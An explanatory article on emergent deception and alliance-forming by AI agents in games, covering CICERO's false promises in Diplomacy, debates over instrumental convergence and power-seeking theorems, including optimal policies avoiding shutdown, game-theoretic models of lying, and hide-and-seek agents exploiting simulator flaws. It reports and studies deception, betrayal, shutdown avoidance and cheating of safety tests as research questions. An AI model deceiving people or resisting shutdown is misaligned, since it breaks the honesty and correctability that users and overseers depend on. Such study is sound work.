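# Emergent deception and alliance-forming in multi-agent AI game environments

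## The question, the games and what would answer it

Researchers use multiplayer games to study how AI agents behave when the other players have their own aims. In some of these games, agents have told other players falsehoods, formed alliances and then attacked their allies. Researchers call such behaviour emergent when it appeared during training or play and no programmer wrote it into the agent. They disagree about what it reveals.

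Much of the disagreement goes back to CICERO, an agent that Meta built in 2022 to play Diplomacy, a board game of war and negotiation. In one game CICERO, playing France, planned with Germany to invade the North Sea, promised to defend England if anyone invaded there, and then told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, called this premeditated deception and counted CICERO among more than a dozen AI systems that have learned to deceive. They also worry about fraud, election tampering and AI systems that cheat safety tests.

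Michael Rovatsos, a professor of AI at the University of Edinburgh, interpreted the same evidence as ordinary play. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to paper suggesting AI systems are already skilled at deceiving* (2024), he wrote that backstabbing is as common in Diplomacy as bluffing is in poker, and that anyone who plays against an AI should know it can do the same. Daniel Chavez Heras of King's College London added that the systems "are performing as they are supposed to".

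The two sides mostly agree that CICERO misled people. Anthony Cohn of the University of Leeds, in the same collection, found the case for deception convincing and the lying "entirely unsurprising". A post on the forum LessWrong, *we need to talk about cicero*, rejects the defence that CICERO merely changed its mind and counts many lies, but still calls lying in a game that rewards it "at worst banal". The two sides disagree about what the lying implies. The convergent-skill reading holds that deception and alliance-building arise in games because they are useful under many objectives, so agents with other goals in other settings will tend to acquire them too. Under the built-in-incentive reading, the behaviour shows only what a particular game, role, prompt or set of training data called for.

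### Instrumental convergence

The convergent-skill reading rests on instrumental convergence, the claim that some means, such as resources or influence, help with a wide range of final goals, so agents with different goals will tend to pursue them. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) states that attaining such a means must raise the agent's chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". Because the means must also help across situations, a tactic that serves every goal but only within one board game does not qualify.

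Bostrom discussed five kinds of convergent means: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, improving one's cognition, improving one's technology and acquiring resources. Deception and alliances are not among them, but other people have proposed them as candidates. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) includes getting other agents to do what the system wants among the subgoals that would help with many final goals, and gives manipulation and coalitions as two ways to do this. The paper offers this as an example and does not argue for it separately; the formal results it cites concern power in general.

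Parts of Bostrom's paper weaken this argument. He notes that an agent nobody trusts may miss out on good deals, so it might adopt keeping its commitments as a final goal and let its partners verify that it has done so. Honesty would then be the useful means. He also cautions that the possible presence of powerful rivals, which a game with several players has, complicates the reasoning in ways that nobody fully understands. Finally, he thinks one can predict which instrumental values agents will pursue, but not the specific actions they will take to pursue them. A false promise about the North Sea is a specific action, so anyone who wants to count it as support for the thesis has to show that promises of this kind help agents achieve their goals in many other situations.

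### Deception, alliance and betrayal

Deception means causing another agent to hold a false belief because this serves the deceiver's ends, which for a trained agent can be whatever its training rewarded. Park and colleagues use a very similar definition. They require only a regular pattern of behaviour that produces false beliefs in the service of some outcome other than truth, whether or not the system literally has beliefs and goals. Rovatsos objects to even this much psychology because, in his view, AI systems have no concept of deceiving. But the behavioural definition is enough to pose the question, because a habit of misleading people would matter whatever went on inside the system. It also covers deception without words. Park and colleagues include AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the video game StarCraft II, which sent forces towards places it was not going to attack, and Pluribus,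 a poker agent that bluffed people into folding.

Equivocation is milder: it misleads by vagueness or omission, without asserting anything known to be false.

An alliance is cooperation between agents who do not share a reward and can each stop cooperating. Two players whose only reward is a single team score are teammates rather than allies. Betrayal is acting against an ally who was relying on an agreement or on an established pattern of cooperation. Betrayal and deception often occur together, but either can occur alone. A Diplomacy player who promises peace in good faith and attacks a game year later, when the board has changed, betrays an ally even though the promise was sincere. In a hidden-role game, a killer who denies being one deceives the other players without betraying an ally.

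### The four games

Diplomacy has seven players, each controlling a European power before the First World War. Under Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), the first player to control 18 of the 34 supply centres, the provinces that sustain armies and fleets, wins. The survivors can also agree to share a draw, or the players can set a time or turn limit, after which whoever holds the most centres wins. Everyone sees the whole board. Before each turn the players talk, in private if they like, for 15 minutes (30 before the opening turn), and then all write their orders in secret and reveal them simultaneously. Agreements are not binding. All units are equally strong, so an attack on a defended province usually needs support from another unit, which may belong to another player. The Diplomatic Pouch's *Introduction to Diplomacy* describes the essence of good play as being on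 the larger side when two or three powers attack one. Since only one player can reach 18 centres, a player who wants to win outright must at some point pull ahead of every ally.

This makes Diplomacy a mixed-motive game, where the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Lying is so ordinary in the game that the rulebook's worked example of a blocked move has Russia falsely telling Germany that its army will leave Prussia. But the publisher, Renegade Game Studios, also tells beginners in its *Quick Start Rules* that the game is ultimately about building trust, and that a player who lies consistently will run out of willing allies. So the rules permit lying, but it isn't the best policy on every turn.

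OpenAI built a hide-and-seek game for an experiment published in 2019, in which two fixed teams move around a simulated space with walls, boxes and ramps. Each hider earns +1 while all the hiders are out of the seekers' sight and −1 while a seeker can see any of them. The seekers receive the opposite rewards. The seekers cannot move during a preparation phase, which gives the hiders time to run or rearrange the objects. Agents perceive only what is in front of them and in their line of sight. They cannot send messages, and because the teams are fixed and each shares one reward, they have no alliances to break.

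Werewolf is a hidden-role, or social-deduction, game in which a secret minority must avoid being identified by the majority. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares language models using an eight-player version. Two players are werewolves and know each other. The other six start out knowing only their own roles. They are a Seer, who learns another player's role each night, a Doctor, who can shield a player from attack, and four plain villagers. At night the werewolves pick a victim. By day the survivors debate in public and vote on whom to exile, so a werewolf who tells the truth about its role will normally lose. The village wins by exiling both werewolves, and the werewolves win once they equal the other remaining players in number.

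The video game Among Us sets the same conflict on a spaceship. Most players are crewmates with small tasks to complete, while one or more impostors, who know one another, try to kill them unseen. Players move around the ship and see only what is near them. They talk mainly in meetings, which a player can call after finding a body and which can end with a vote to eject a suspect. The crew wins by finishing the tasks or ejecting every impostor. The impostors win by killing until they match the crew in number, or through sabotage that the crew fails to repair. Because players move around and do tasks, impostors can tell a different kind of lie from those in Werewolf, such as claiming to have been in a room where others know they were not.

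| Game | Role that calls for deception | Alliances possible | Talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy | None | Yes | Private and public |
| Hide-and-seek | None | No, fixed teams | None |
| Werewolf | Werewolf | No, fixed teams | Public debate by day |
| Among Us | Impostor | No, fixed teams | Mainly in meetings |

### How the agents come to play

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a number as its reward, and an algorithm adjusts the agent to make choices that led to higher reward more likely. The designers choose the reward, and the agent learns how to get it. In self-play, the agent's opponents are copies or earlier versions of itself, so they improve as it does. OpenAI's hiders and seekers learned this way, and they came to use boxes and ramps without any reward for touching them.

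*AI learns the art of Diplomacy*, from the USC Institute for Creative Technologies, reports that CICERO's strategic module learned by playing against copies of itself, but that the system also drew on 125,261 games people had played online. Of these games, 40,408 included the players' conversations, according to *we need to talk about cicero*. People lie in Diplomacy, so a false promise from CICERO could come from trying to win, from imitating human players, or from both.

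A language-model agent gets most of its knowledge before it plays the game. It receives the state of play as text and returns messages and moves. In Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues' set-up, the model reads a description of the current situation and the history of the game, reasons in private, and must answer with one action in a fixed format. Their Werewolf prompt also instructs each model to put the team's victory above its own survival. Researchers don't have to train such an agent to win at Werewolf, because the prompt supplies the goal and the model's training text already includes many stories about liars.

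### Four tests

Choosing between the readings requires distinguishing an agent's objective from its incentive structure. The objective is what someone trained or told the agent to achieve. The incentive structure is the features of the game that determine which actions are advantageous: whose interests conflict, who knows what, and whether anyone can enforce a promise.

An agent that buys paintings for a museum and an agent that buys land for a railway have unrelated objectives. But if each bargains with a seller who cannot see its budget and charges as much as he thinks it can afford, both gain by understating what they can spend. If the budgets were public, this lie would help neither agent, even though their objectives would be unchanged.

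Small rule changes can do the same in a game. When Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro Preview play all eight seats of Werewolf under common rules, the village won 73.4% of 500 games. The Seer could announce its role at once and the Doctor could protect it every night, which left the werewolves with no good reply. The designers then barred the Doctor from protecting itself or the same player twice running, let tied votes end without an elimination, and rotated the order of speaking and voting. The village's win rate fell to 56.7%. Each role's goal was unchanged, but the Doctor could no longer protect an announced Seer every night.

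One test is to change the objective while keeping the incentives the same. If deception is a convergent means, an agent that lied to conquer Europe should still lie when its goal is to make a profit or protect a third party, as long as lying would still help. On a strong built-in-incentive reading, the lying is tied to the original winning condition or role, so it should stop. This experiment is hard to run cleanly in games. Rewarding all seven Diplomacy players for surviving together, for instance, changes both each player's goal and whose interests conflict.

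The converse test keeps the objective fixed and changes the incentives, for example by making promises enforceable or letting future partners see a player's record. Lying should fall under both the built-in-incentive and convergence readings, because an agent that lies to gain an advantage should stop when lying no longer helps. The readings differ on how large a change this takes. Convergence requires deception to be useful across a wide range of situations, so it should survive many moderate rule changes, whereas deception that depended on one peculiar set of rules should disappear quickly. Lying that continues when the agent gains nothing from it fits neither reading well and suggests habit or imitation.

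It also matters whether anyone asked for the behaviour, through a role, a prompt or human examples. When a model playing a werewolf denies its role, that is good evidence that it can deceive competently, but poor evidence that it would have chosen to lie unasked. On the convergent-skill reading, deception should also appear where nobody requested it, especially in agents trained without human examples. On the built-in-incentive reading, it comes from a request or from the data. Cohn gives both sorts of explanation, saying that game-playing agents lie because deception is part of a winning strategy, and that language models lie because their training text, including plays and novels, is full of deception.

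The remaining test is whether a learned behaviour transfers to new opponents, new games or tasks outside games. A general skill should carry over at least in part, while a set of responses fitted to one game should not. But a failure to transfer would not rule out instrumental convergence. Agents could learn to lie from scratch in a hundred different games because lying helps in each, without carrying anything from one to the next.

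Both readings can be partly right, as the sceptics' own remarks show. Rovatsos holds that AI systems will optimise using all available options, so designers can avoid deception only by removing it as an option. Chavez Heras calls games like Diplomacy "models of the world" and asks why a system wouldn't pick up deceit, which exists in the world, if deceit helps it reach its goals. Both men explain CICERO's lies by its incentives, and both explanations would apply to any capable agent in a similar position, whatever its goal. How worrying that is depends on how common such positions are outside games. Park and colleagues themselves say that deception is especially likely to emerge when designers train a system to win games with a social element, and researchers have looked for it most often in those games.

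## When lying and alliances pay in theory

We can study how common such positions are without training an agent, by writing down a model of a world and counting the goals for which a given move is best. The best-known theorem on instrumental convergence works this way. It concerns power in a world with a single agent, so applying it to lies and alliances takes some game theory.

### The power theorem

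In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) modelled the world as a Markov decision process. This is a set of states, such as positions on a map, with actions that move the agent between them, sometimes with an element of chance. A reward function represents a goal by giving each state a number. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards more the further they are in the future. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy collects more discounted reward.

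They defined the power of a state as how well an optimal agent would do from there, averaged over many reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V\*(s, γ) is the maximum discounted reward the agent can collect from state s under the reward function R, and E is the average over a distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the starting state, because the agent cannot control where it starts. The fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

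Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent that can never leave its state has a power of 1/2. If it can choose between two states and stay in the better one, its power is 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. A very patient agent with three such states to choose from has a power of 3/4. Power rises with the number of options, even though the example doesn't specify the agent's goal.

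However, these averages depend on the distribution. Someone who is sure that the agent cares only about the dead end will calculate that the dead end has the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore counted permutations, the different ways to shuffle a reward function's rewards among the states. If the paths on the right include a copy of all the paths on the left, plus some extra ones, then swapping the copied states turns every shuffle that makes left better into one that makes right better. So at least as many shuffles favour right as favour left, whatever the original reward function.

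"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" shows that when agents maximise average reward over the long run, their optimal policies tend to end up in the larger of two sets of lasting outcomes. Shutdown is usually a single state with no exit, so most reward functions make it best to avoid it. In Pac-Man, for example, if the maze and ghosts stay but the usual score is removed, most reward functions still favour staying alive over running into a ghost.

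The proof requires a finite world that the agent can fully observe, an optimal policy and the right symmetries. Even then, seeking more power is not always optimal. In one of the paper's examples, an agent chooses between a state from which it can reach three lasting outcomes and a state from which it can reach only two of them. The first state has more power (3/4 against 2/3), but it is a detour, so with random rewards, going there is optimal only a third of the time.

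In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) relaxed the assumption of optimality and extended the theorems to many decision-making procedures. He also imagined agents that train together on many tasks and come to value staying alive, gaining resources and forming coalitions with other AIs, because these helped during training. But he called this scenario implausibly specific and used it only as an illustration.

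The assumption that matters most for deception is that there is only one agent. Other players can appear only as fixed parts of the environment, as the ghosts do in Pac-Man, so the agent has nobody to persuade. Turner and colleagues conjectured that optimal policies tend to gather resources at other agents' expense, but acknowledged that they did not yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers others.

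### Two philosophical objections

The theorem is most informative when one choice keeps open every option that another does, plus others. Lying seldom meets this condition, because it opens some options and puts others at risk. If France falsely promises England peace, France can still give any order it could have given before, and it may gain the advantage of surprise. But if England finds out, France loses every plan that needed English help.

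*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) shows that refining the definition of power will not fully solve this problem. Tarsney measures an agent's power by the range of probabilities it can give to the possible final outcomes. If one option's range includes all of another's and more, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose the option with the larger range. He calls this a "non-trivial grain of truth" in the convergence thesis. But the ranges of real options rarely contain one another in this way, and he proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to choose.

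His proof uses a choice between two options, which can be illustrated with ten possible outcomes. A veto lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. A boost lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/4, leaving the other nine at 1/12 each. An agent that is content with every outcome but one should take the veto, which guarantees success, while the boost succeeds 11 times in 12. An agent that wants exactly one outcome should take the boost, because a 1/4 chance is better than 1/9. Which option gives the agent more power therefore depends on its goal.

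The same reasoning applies to betrayal in Diplomacy. A player who values only outright victory has more reason to risk an alliance on a surprise attack than one content with a shared draw, who mainly needs reliable allies to avoid elimination. Tarsney makes an exception for absolute or nearly absolute power, which agents with almost any goal would be tempted to seek. He thinks we may learn relatively little from convergence in a world of many actors, where nobody can hope for that much power and seizing power is risky. Diplomacy resembles this world for most of a game, until one player is close to winning.

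Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes a different step. Bostrom moves from the claim that certain means would help an agent achieve its goals (which Thorstad calls Goal Realization) to the claim that agents are likely to pursue those means (Goal Pursuit). Thorstad points out that the second claim doesn't follow from the first. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An agent could likewise recognise that a lie would help and decline to tell it.

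This objection is weaker inside a game than outside. An agent rewarded only for winning has no competing value to hold it back, so it is much more likely to lie when lying is useful. For the same reason, such an agent is a poor guide to systems that developers have also trained to be honest.

Thorstad also objects to the counting of goals. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Designers could then remove the danger simply by telling agents about Dreamland. Alternatively, a sophisticated agent would see that these states are much alike and value them similarly, in which case counting states is a poor guide to its behaviour. Thorstad adds that a shuffled goal may be one the agent could never easily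 have had. He values helping an old lady across the road and abhors robbing her. One can write down the reverse preferences, but that doesn't mean he could easily have had them.

He is right that training does not choose goals at random, but he mainly argues against the claim that AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. The view that lying and alliance-forming in games are convergent skills requires only that they help agents achieve many of the goals people actually give them.

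### Power among several agents

*Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, a forum post by Jacob Stavrianos and Alexander Turner (listed as midco and TurnTrout, 2021), extends the definition of power to several players. In its model, each player privately receives a goal, then all players act at once. A player's power is the best reward it could expect, averaged over the goals it might have, while the other players' strategies stay fixed.

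They then considered constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total. In these games, the players' powers add up to at least that total, and to exactly that total when every player is making the best response to the others, called a Nash equilibrium.

In matching pennies, two players each show a coin. One player, the matcher, wins 1 from the other if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ, so their winnings always total 0. A player's power is the most they could expect to win given how the other plays. If both always show heads, the matcher already gets 1, and the other player could get 1 by switching to tails. Their powers add up to 2, although they can't both win. If both toss their coins instead, neither can expect to gain by changing strategy, and the sum falls to 0. Better play leaves fewer mistakes to exploit, so each player's power increasingly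 comes at another's expense, which Stavrianos calls power-scarcity.

At the other extreme, when all players have identical rewards, he suspects that each can have as much power as in its best case. The follow-up post *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility* hypothesizes a broader link between how well agents' goals agree and how scarce power is, with both results as limiting cases.

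Edouard Harris studied the middle ground in 2022 by calculating agents' power in small grid worlds. *Instrumental convergence* (Harris and simonsdsuo, 2022) continued the work on a larger grid. One agent, representing a human, first learned the best policy for each of many goals while alone on the grid. A second agent, representing a fast-learning AI, then learned its best response to the first agent's fixed policy. On a three-by-three grid, the two agents had 81 possible combinations of positions.

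When both agents always had the same goal, the human agent had more power if the AI agent also stood in the centre, where it had the most moves available. When Harris drew their goals independently, the ranking reversed, and the human agent had the most power when it stood in the centre and the AI agent was in a corner. Each agent's goal was easier to reach when the other had less freedom, even though the goals were not designed to conflict.

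This comes closer to convergence among rivals than the single-agent theorem does, but it is still some way from deception. The grids have no messages, hidden roles or third player to ally with, and the human agent learns without expecting another agent to be present. Stavrianos's definition also has a gap, because it measures what a player can do while the others' strategies stay fixed, whereas promises and lies are useful because they change what the other players do.

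### Three players and one prize

The simplest game in which alliances matter has three players and a prize of 1. Any two of them can take the prize and divide it as they like, leaving the third with nothing.

Suppose Ana and Ben agree to take half each. Cleo can offer Ben 0.6 to join her instead, which leaves her with 0.4 rather than nothing. Ana can then offer Cleo 0.5, which is more than Cleo would get with Ben. Ben is now left out and can make either of them a new offer. An equal three-way split is also unstable, because any two players would hold only 2/3 between them when together they could take 1.

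No division is stable. For nobody to have a reason to defect, each pair must already be getting at least 1 between them. Write the players' shares as a, b and c:

a + b ≥ 1, b + c ≥ 1 and a + c ≥ 1

Adding these gives 2(a + b + c) ≥ 3, so the shares would have to total at least 1.5, but the prize is only 1.

Players have a reason to form and break alliances whatever they plan to do with the prize. One might want to fund a hospital and another to buy a yacht, but each would still have reason to find a partner and to worry about losing that partner to a better offer. This pressure is convergent, meaning that it arises from many different goals, though not from all of them. Three players who cared only about equal treatment would each take a third and turn down any better offer. A binding contract would also stop the cycle as soon as two players signed it.

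In a two-player zero-sum game, one side's gain is always the other's loss, so the players have no reason to form an alliance. Any agreement that gave one player more than it could secure alone would give the other less, so the other would refuse. A player can still benefit from deceptive moves, such as betting on a weak hand in poker, because the opponent can't safely ignore a bet. But the opponent has no reason to act on what the player merely says.

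In a game of pure common interest, the players always receive the same reward, so a player who deceives a partner into choosing badly loses just as much as the partner does. Neither player gains by lying if both reason well. Unenforced promises and lies therefore have the most scope in mixed-motive games like Diplomacy, where players have some reason both to listen to each other and to mislead.

### When anyone believes talk

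If Cleo can promise Ben 0.6 and then refuse to pay, Ben has to decide whether to believe her. Economists call such a promise cheap talk because making it doesn't itself change either player's payoff and nobody can enforce it. The standard analysis is Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, one player knows a fact and sends a message about it to the other, who then chooses an action that affects both. They showed that the closer the players' interests are, the more the message can convey.

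In their best-known example, the fact is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. It could be the size of the force an attack needs. The listener wants to send exactly that much, while the speaker, an ally, wants the listener to send a little more. This extra amount is the bias.

If the bias is 0.1, the speaker can't credibly report the exact number, because the listener knows that the speaker would exaggerate. But the speaker can credibly say whether the need is low (below 0.3) or high (above 0.3). The listener then sends the average for that range, 0.15 or 0.65. A speaker whose true need is 0.3 would like 0.4, which is halfway between those amounts, so either message is equally good. Speakers with a lower need prefer to say "low", and those with a higher need prefer to say "high". Once the bias reaches 0.25, the speaker can't credibly report even a range, and the listener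 does best to ignore the message.

No one in this model lies successfully. The speaker is vague, and the listener allows for the speaker's motives and makes estimates that are right on average. So deception works on a careful listener only if there is a conflict of interest and the listener is unsure whose interests the speaker shares.

Players in Diplomacy face this uncertainty. If eight out of ten neighbours who promise peace mean it, relying on such promises can be sensible, and the two liars benefit from the trust that the other eight have earned. As lies become more common, players trust promises less and liars gain less from lying.

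In Werewolf, everyone claims to be on the village's side, so the claim carries no information. In a game with eight players, two of them werewolves, a villager who knows only their own role gives each other player a 2/7 chance of being a werewolf, and hearing a denial doesn't change this. A werewolf still has to deny it, because a confession would raise the chance to 1. The lie helps the werewolf by keeping the village ignorant, even when it persuades nobody.

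### What a lie costs

A liar who will meet the same partner again has to weigh the immediate gain against the value of the alliance. The lie gains g now, the ally detects it with probability p, and the alliance is worth c in each round. A discount factor d, like γ in the power theorem, sets how much the next round counts compared with the present one.

If the ally finds out, the liar loses c in every later round. In present terms this costs c·d + c·d² + c·d³ and so on, which adds up to c·d/(1 − d). Multiplying by the chance of detection gives the expected cost, so the lie pays when

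g > p·c·d/(1 − d)

Suppose a lie gains 3 and has a one in two chance of being detected, which would end an alliance worth 1 per round. With a discount factor d of 0.9, the expected loss is 0.5 × 1 × 9 = 4.5, so honesty is better. At d = 0.8, the expected loss is 0.5 × 1 × 4 = 2, so lying is better. The gain and expected loss are equal at d = 6/7, or about 0.86. One can also read d as the chance that the game continues after each round, in which case 0.9 means nine more rounds on average and 0.8 means four.

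The same threshold applies to an agent that lies in every round until its ally catches it. At d = 0.9, lying this way is worth about 7.3 in total, compared with 10 for honesty. At d = 0.8, it is worth about 6.7, compared with 5 for honesty.

The condition rests on several assumptions:

- The ally detects a lie before the next round or never, and never mistakes an honest partner for a liar.
- Detection ends the alliance for good and has no other effect.
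- The gain and the alliance's value stay constant, and the ally would otherwise remain loyal.
- The agent cares only about its expected total reward.

Changing these assumptions can change the answer. If three allies hear about the lie and each withdraws help worth 1 per round, the expected loss at d = 0.8 rises from 2 to 6, and honesty becomes the better choice. Experimenters have tested a related idea by having Diplomacy agents punish partners who break agreements. A known final round favors lying, because d is effectively zero and any lie that brings an immediate gain is worthwhile. A betrayal that wins the game outright also leaves no future help to lose, which helps explain why a reliable ally in Diplomacy may attack near the end.

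The gain from the lie (g) and the value of the alliance (c) could be measured in supply centres, money or votes. An agent's goal affects the condition only through g, c and the weight the agent gives to the future (d). Two agents with unrelated goals, like the buyers for the museum and the railway, should therefore make the same choice if they have the same g, c and d. Lowering d from 0.9 to 0.8 reverses that choice for both.

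### From useful to learned

Deception is useful for many different objectives when agents compete for something that serves most goals and each knows things about itself that the others can't check. The others must also have enough reason to listen that words or gestures affect what they do, and the deception must be hard to detect or the liar must have little to lose if caught. Alliances become useful when two agents can achieve together what neither can alone, and they become fragile when a third agent can make a better offer. Bargaining over a contract can meet all of these conditions, just as a board game can.

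An agent in such a situation may still never learn to lie. Turner and colleagues illustrate the general problem with a state that leads to two valuable outcomes, each reached by only one of an astronomically large number of actions. This state has a lot of power by their formal definition, but an agent that learns by trying actions at random will almost certainly find neither outcome. It would do better to go to a state with fewer possible outcomes if it can find them.

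In a note above Stavrianos's post, Turner also says that treating a reward function as an agent's goal is a misconception that can seriously damage one's understanding of AI. In his view, reward shapes an agent's internal workings during training, but the agent need not end up seeking reward. A trained agent therefore will not necessarily lie, even when lying would earn more reward.

Lies told in words are especially hard to discover from scratch. Agents that start out sending random messages have no reason to heed one another's, and a sender gains nothing from a false message that nobody acts on. Such an agent can profit from lying only after others have learned to respond to its messages, which usually means that messages have been informative for a while. Feinting or hiding an object requires no shared language, so an agent could discover these tactics much earlier.

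## Hide-and-seek and hidden-role agents trained from scratch

Agents that learn only by playing one another allow a cleaner test of emergent deception than agents that learned from human games or text. They start out acting more or less at random and never see how people play, so if they deceive each other, they didn't learn it by imitating people. The best-known experiment of this kind used OpenAI's hide-and-seek game. *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019) reported that agents learned to build forts and climb ramps for a reward that depended almost entirely on who could see whom. Researchers later trained agents from scratch in hidden-role games, where deception is easier to look for.

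### Training the hiders and seekers

Each game lasted 240 time steps. Nobody scored during the first 96, the preparation phase, so anything the hiders did in that time could only help them later. After that, each team gained or lost 1 point at every step, depending on whether a seeker could see any hider. Agents that strayed too far outside an 18-metre square lost 10 points. The agents received no other reward.

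Each arena contained one to three agents per team, three to nine boxes, two ramps and, usually, randomly arranged walls and rooms. An agent could move, grab an object in front of it or lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object could unlock it.

All the agents used copies of one neural network with 1.6 million parameters, but each acted on its own observations. The training algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected, and limits how much each update can change the agent's behaviour. A second network, the critic, supplied the expectation and could see the whole arena during training, including things hidden from the agent. When Baker and colleagues restricted the critic to the agent's own view, the agents did not get past the third of their six strategies with the same amount of computation.

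In the default setup, the agents needed 132.3 million games, which took 34 hours, to reach the fourth strategy. Each update used 64,000 short stretches of play. With 16,000 or fewer, the agents never reached that strategy.

### Six strategies

The strategies appeared in this order:

1. The seekers learned to chase and the hiders to run away. Running gave poor protection, so the hiders had a reason to find something better.
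2. After about 25 million games, the hiders pushed boxes together or against walls and locked them to make forts. The seekers could no longer win by chasing.
3. After another 75 million games, the seekers dragged ramps up to the forts and jumped in, so a closed fort was no longer safe.
4. About 10 million games later, the hiders began moving the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there before building. This seemed to leave the seekers without a useful tool.
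5. After 380 million games in total, the seekers brought a box to a locked ramp, climbed on top of the box and "surfed" it to the fort. Every unlocked box was now a threat.
6. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before they built their fort. Teams of one or two often ran out of time to do this, which probably explains why the hiders' average reward kept falling.

Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, had coined the term "autocurriculum" for such a sequence. In machine learning, a curriculum is a series of tasks that a researcher arranges to help an agent learn. In an autocurriculum, the agents create the series themselves, because each improvement by one agent creates a new problem for the others. Leibo and colleagues give the example of a person who places stones alone on a Go board, trying to surround as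 much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge, and then there is nothing left to learn unless an opponent is added, which turns the puzzle into Go.

An autocurriculum can also cycle through the same strategies, as when rock-paper-scissors players keep switching to whatever beats the last move. Hide-and-seek did progress, but Baker and colleagues thought it unlikely to go beyond six strategies. Progress also depended on varied arenas. With no walls and one agent per team, the hiders learned only to run away and to carry boxes as shields.

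The designers had expected the fourth strategy to be the last. Box surfing worked because an agent could push itself along even when it wasn't touching the ground, so a seeker that gripped the box beneath it moved the box too. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe other surprises in *AI Finds A Way*. In an early version without boundaries, the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. In a later version, they pushed ramps into a corner at the right angle to force the ramps through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. Nobody had asked for these tricks or known they were possible, but the agents were exploiting flaws in the simulator rather than another agent's beliefs.

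Later researchers have reproduced much of the main sequence. *SRL* (2023) reran the game on a faster training system, with the same arena, network and training settings. Its agents went through the first four strategies up to five times as fast as OpenAI's. They also learned to lock the ramps in an arena twice the size, though this took almost twice as long with the same computing resources. Yi Wu worked on both this study and OpenAI's, so the check was not fully independent. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) also reports four stages, in a simpler version with one room, one box and one ramp.

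Other apparent replications are weaker evidence. *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem* (Kamal, Niazi and Afzal, 2023) used flying agents, rewarded hiders for closing doors and made the arena harder over four hand-designed levels. In a comparison without the levels, the hiders learned only to run away. The agents in *AgentGarten* (2026) began building shelters and using ramps within a handful of games, but they were pretrained models that wrote down lessons for their successors. They had already learned what ramps are for in pretraining, so their speed doesn't show what agents can discover from scratch.

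### Whether the skills carried over

Baker and colleagues compared competition with intrinsic motivation, another way to train agents without specifying each task. Intrinsic motivation rewards an agent for exploring, for instance by rewarding it more for reaching situations it has rarely visited. When the researchers defined a situation only by the positions of the boxes, the agent moved the boxes a great deal. When they added rotation and speed, or used the full set of observations, it moved them much less. A second method, which rewards agents for reaching situations that a network predicts poorly, did slightly better than counting visits when both used the full observations. Exploration therefore led to useful handling of objects only when the designers first chose the features that mattered, a step that was unnecessary with competition.

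"Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula" also tests whether what the agents learned in hide-and-seek helped them in five new single-agent tasks. For four of the tasks, the researchers replaced the trained network's final layer and continued training. They compared the results with those of agents trained from scratch and agents first trained with rewards for reaching rarely visited states. For the fifth task, counting objects, they froze the network and trained only a small add-on to read answers from its memory.

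| Task | What the agent had to do | Result of prior hide-and-seek training |
|---|---|---|
| Object Counting | Predict how many of six boxes went left or right, long after they had disappeared behind walls | Slightly worse than prior exploration |
| Lock and Return | Find a box, lock it and return to the start | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Sequential Lock | Discover the right order in which to lock four boxes | Slightly better than both alternatives |
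| Construction from Blueprint | Put a box on each marked site | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Shelter Construction | Surround a cylinder with boxes | Same final score as starting from scratch, but slightly slower learning |

The last result is the most surprising, because the hiders had practised building shelters. OpenAI noted that the agents could place objects precisely to build a fort during the game but couldn't use this skill in other contexts with only a small amount of new training. Baker and colleagues suspected that the agents' skills were entangled, so that retraining could not easily separate moving a box from the rest of hide-and-seek. They attributed the gains on other tasks to the network reusing the way it represented its surroundings.

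Tests of agents from different points in training partly support this explanation. On Lock and Return, agents from the sixth phase did 20% better than agents from the first, which suggests that their memory had improved. On the two building tasks, agents that had learned only to run and chase did about as well as those that had learned to build forts. Small changes within hide-and-seek caused less trouble. Agents trained with up to three hiders and two ramps lost reward only gradually when the researchers raised the numbers to six hiders or four ramps.

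### From forts to lies

The hide-and-seek study contains no evidence of alliances or lying because it had fixed teams, shared rewards and no messages. A later OpenAI study of team formation gave agents more choice. Nobody tested whether one hide-and-seek agent caused another to hold a false belief. Hiding doesn't require a false belief, since a seeker outside a closed fort can be right about where the hiders are and still be unable to see them.

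The study contains evidence of coordination within teams. Hiders often fetched separate boxes for a shared fort. When they had to lock all the boxes to stop seekers from surfing on them, teams of two and three locked 25% and 36% more boxes, respectively, than a single hider did.

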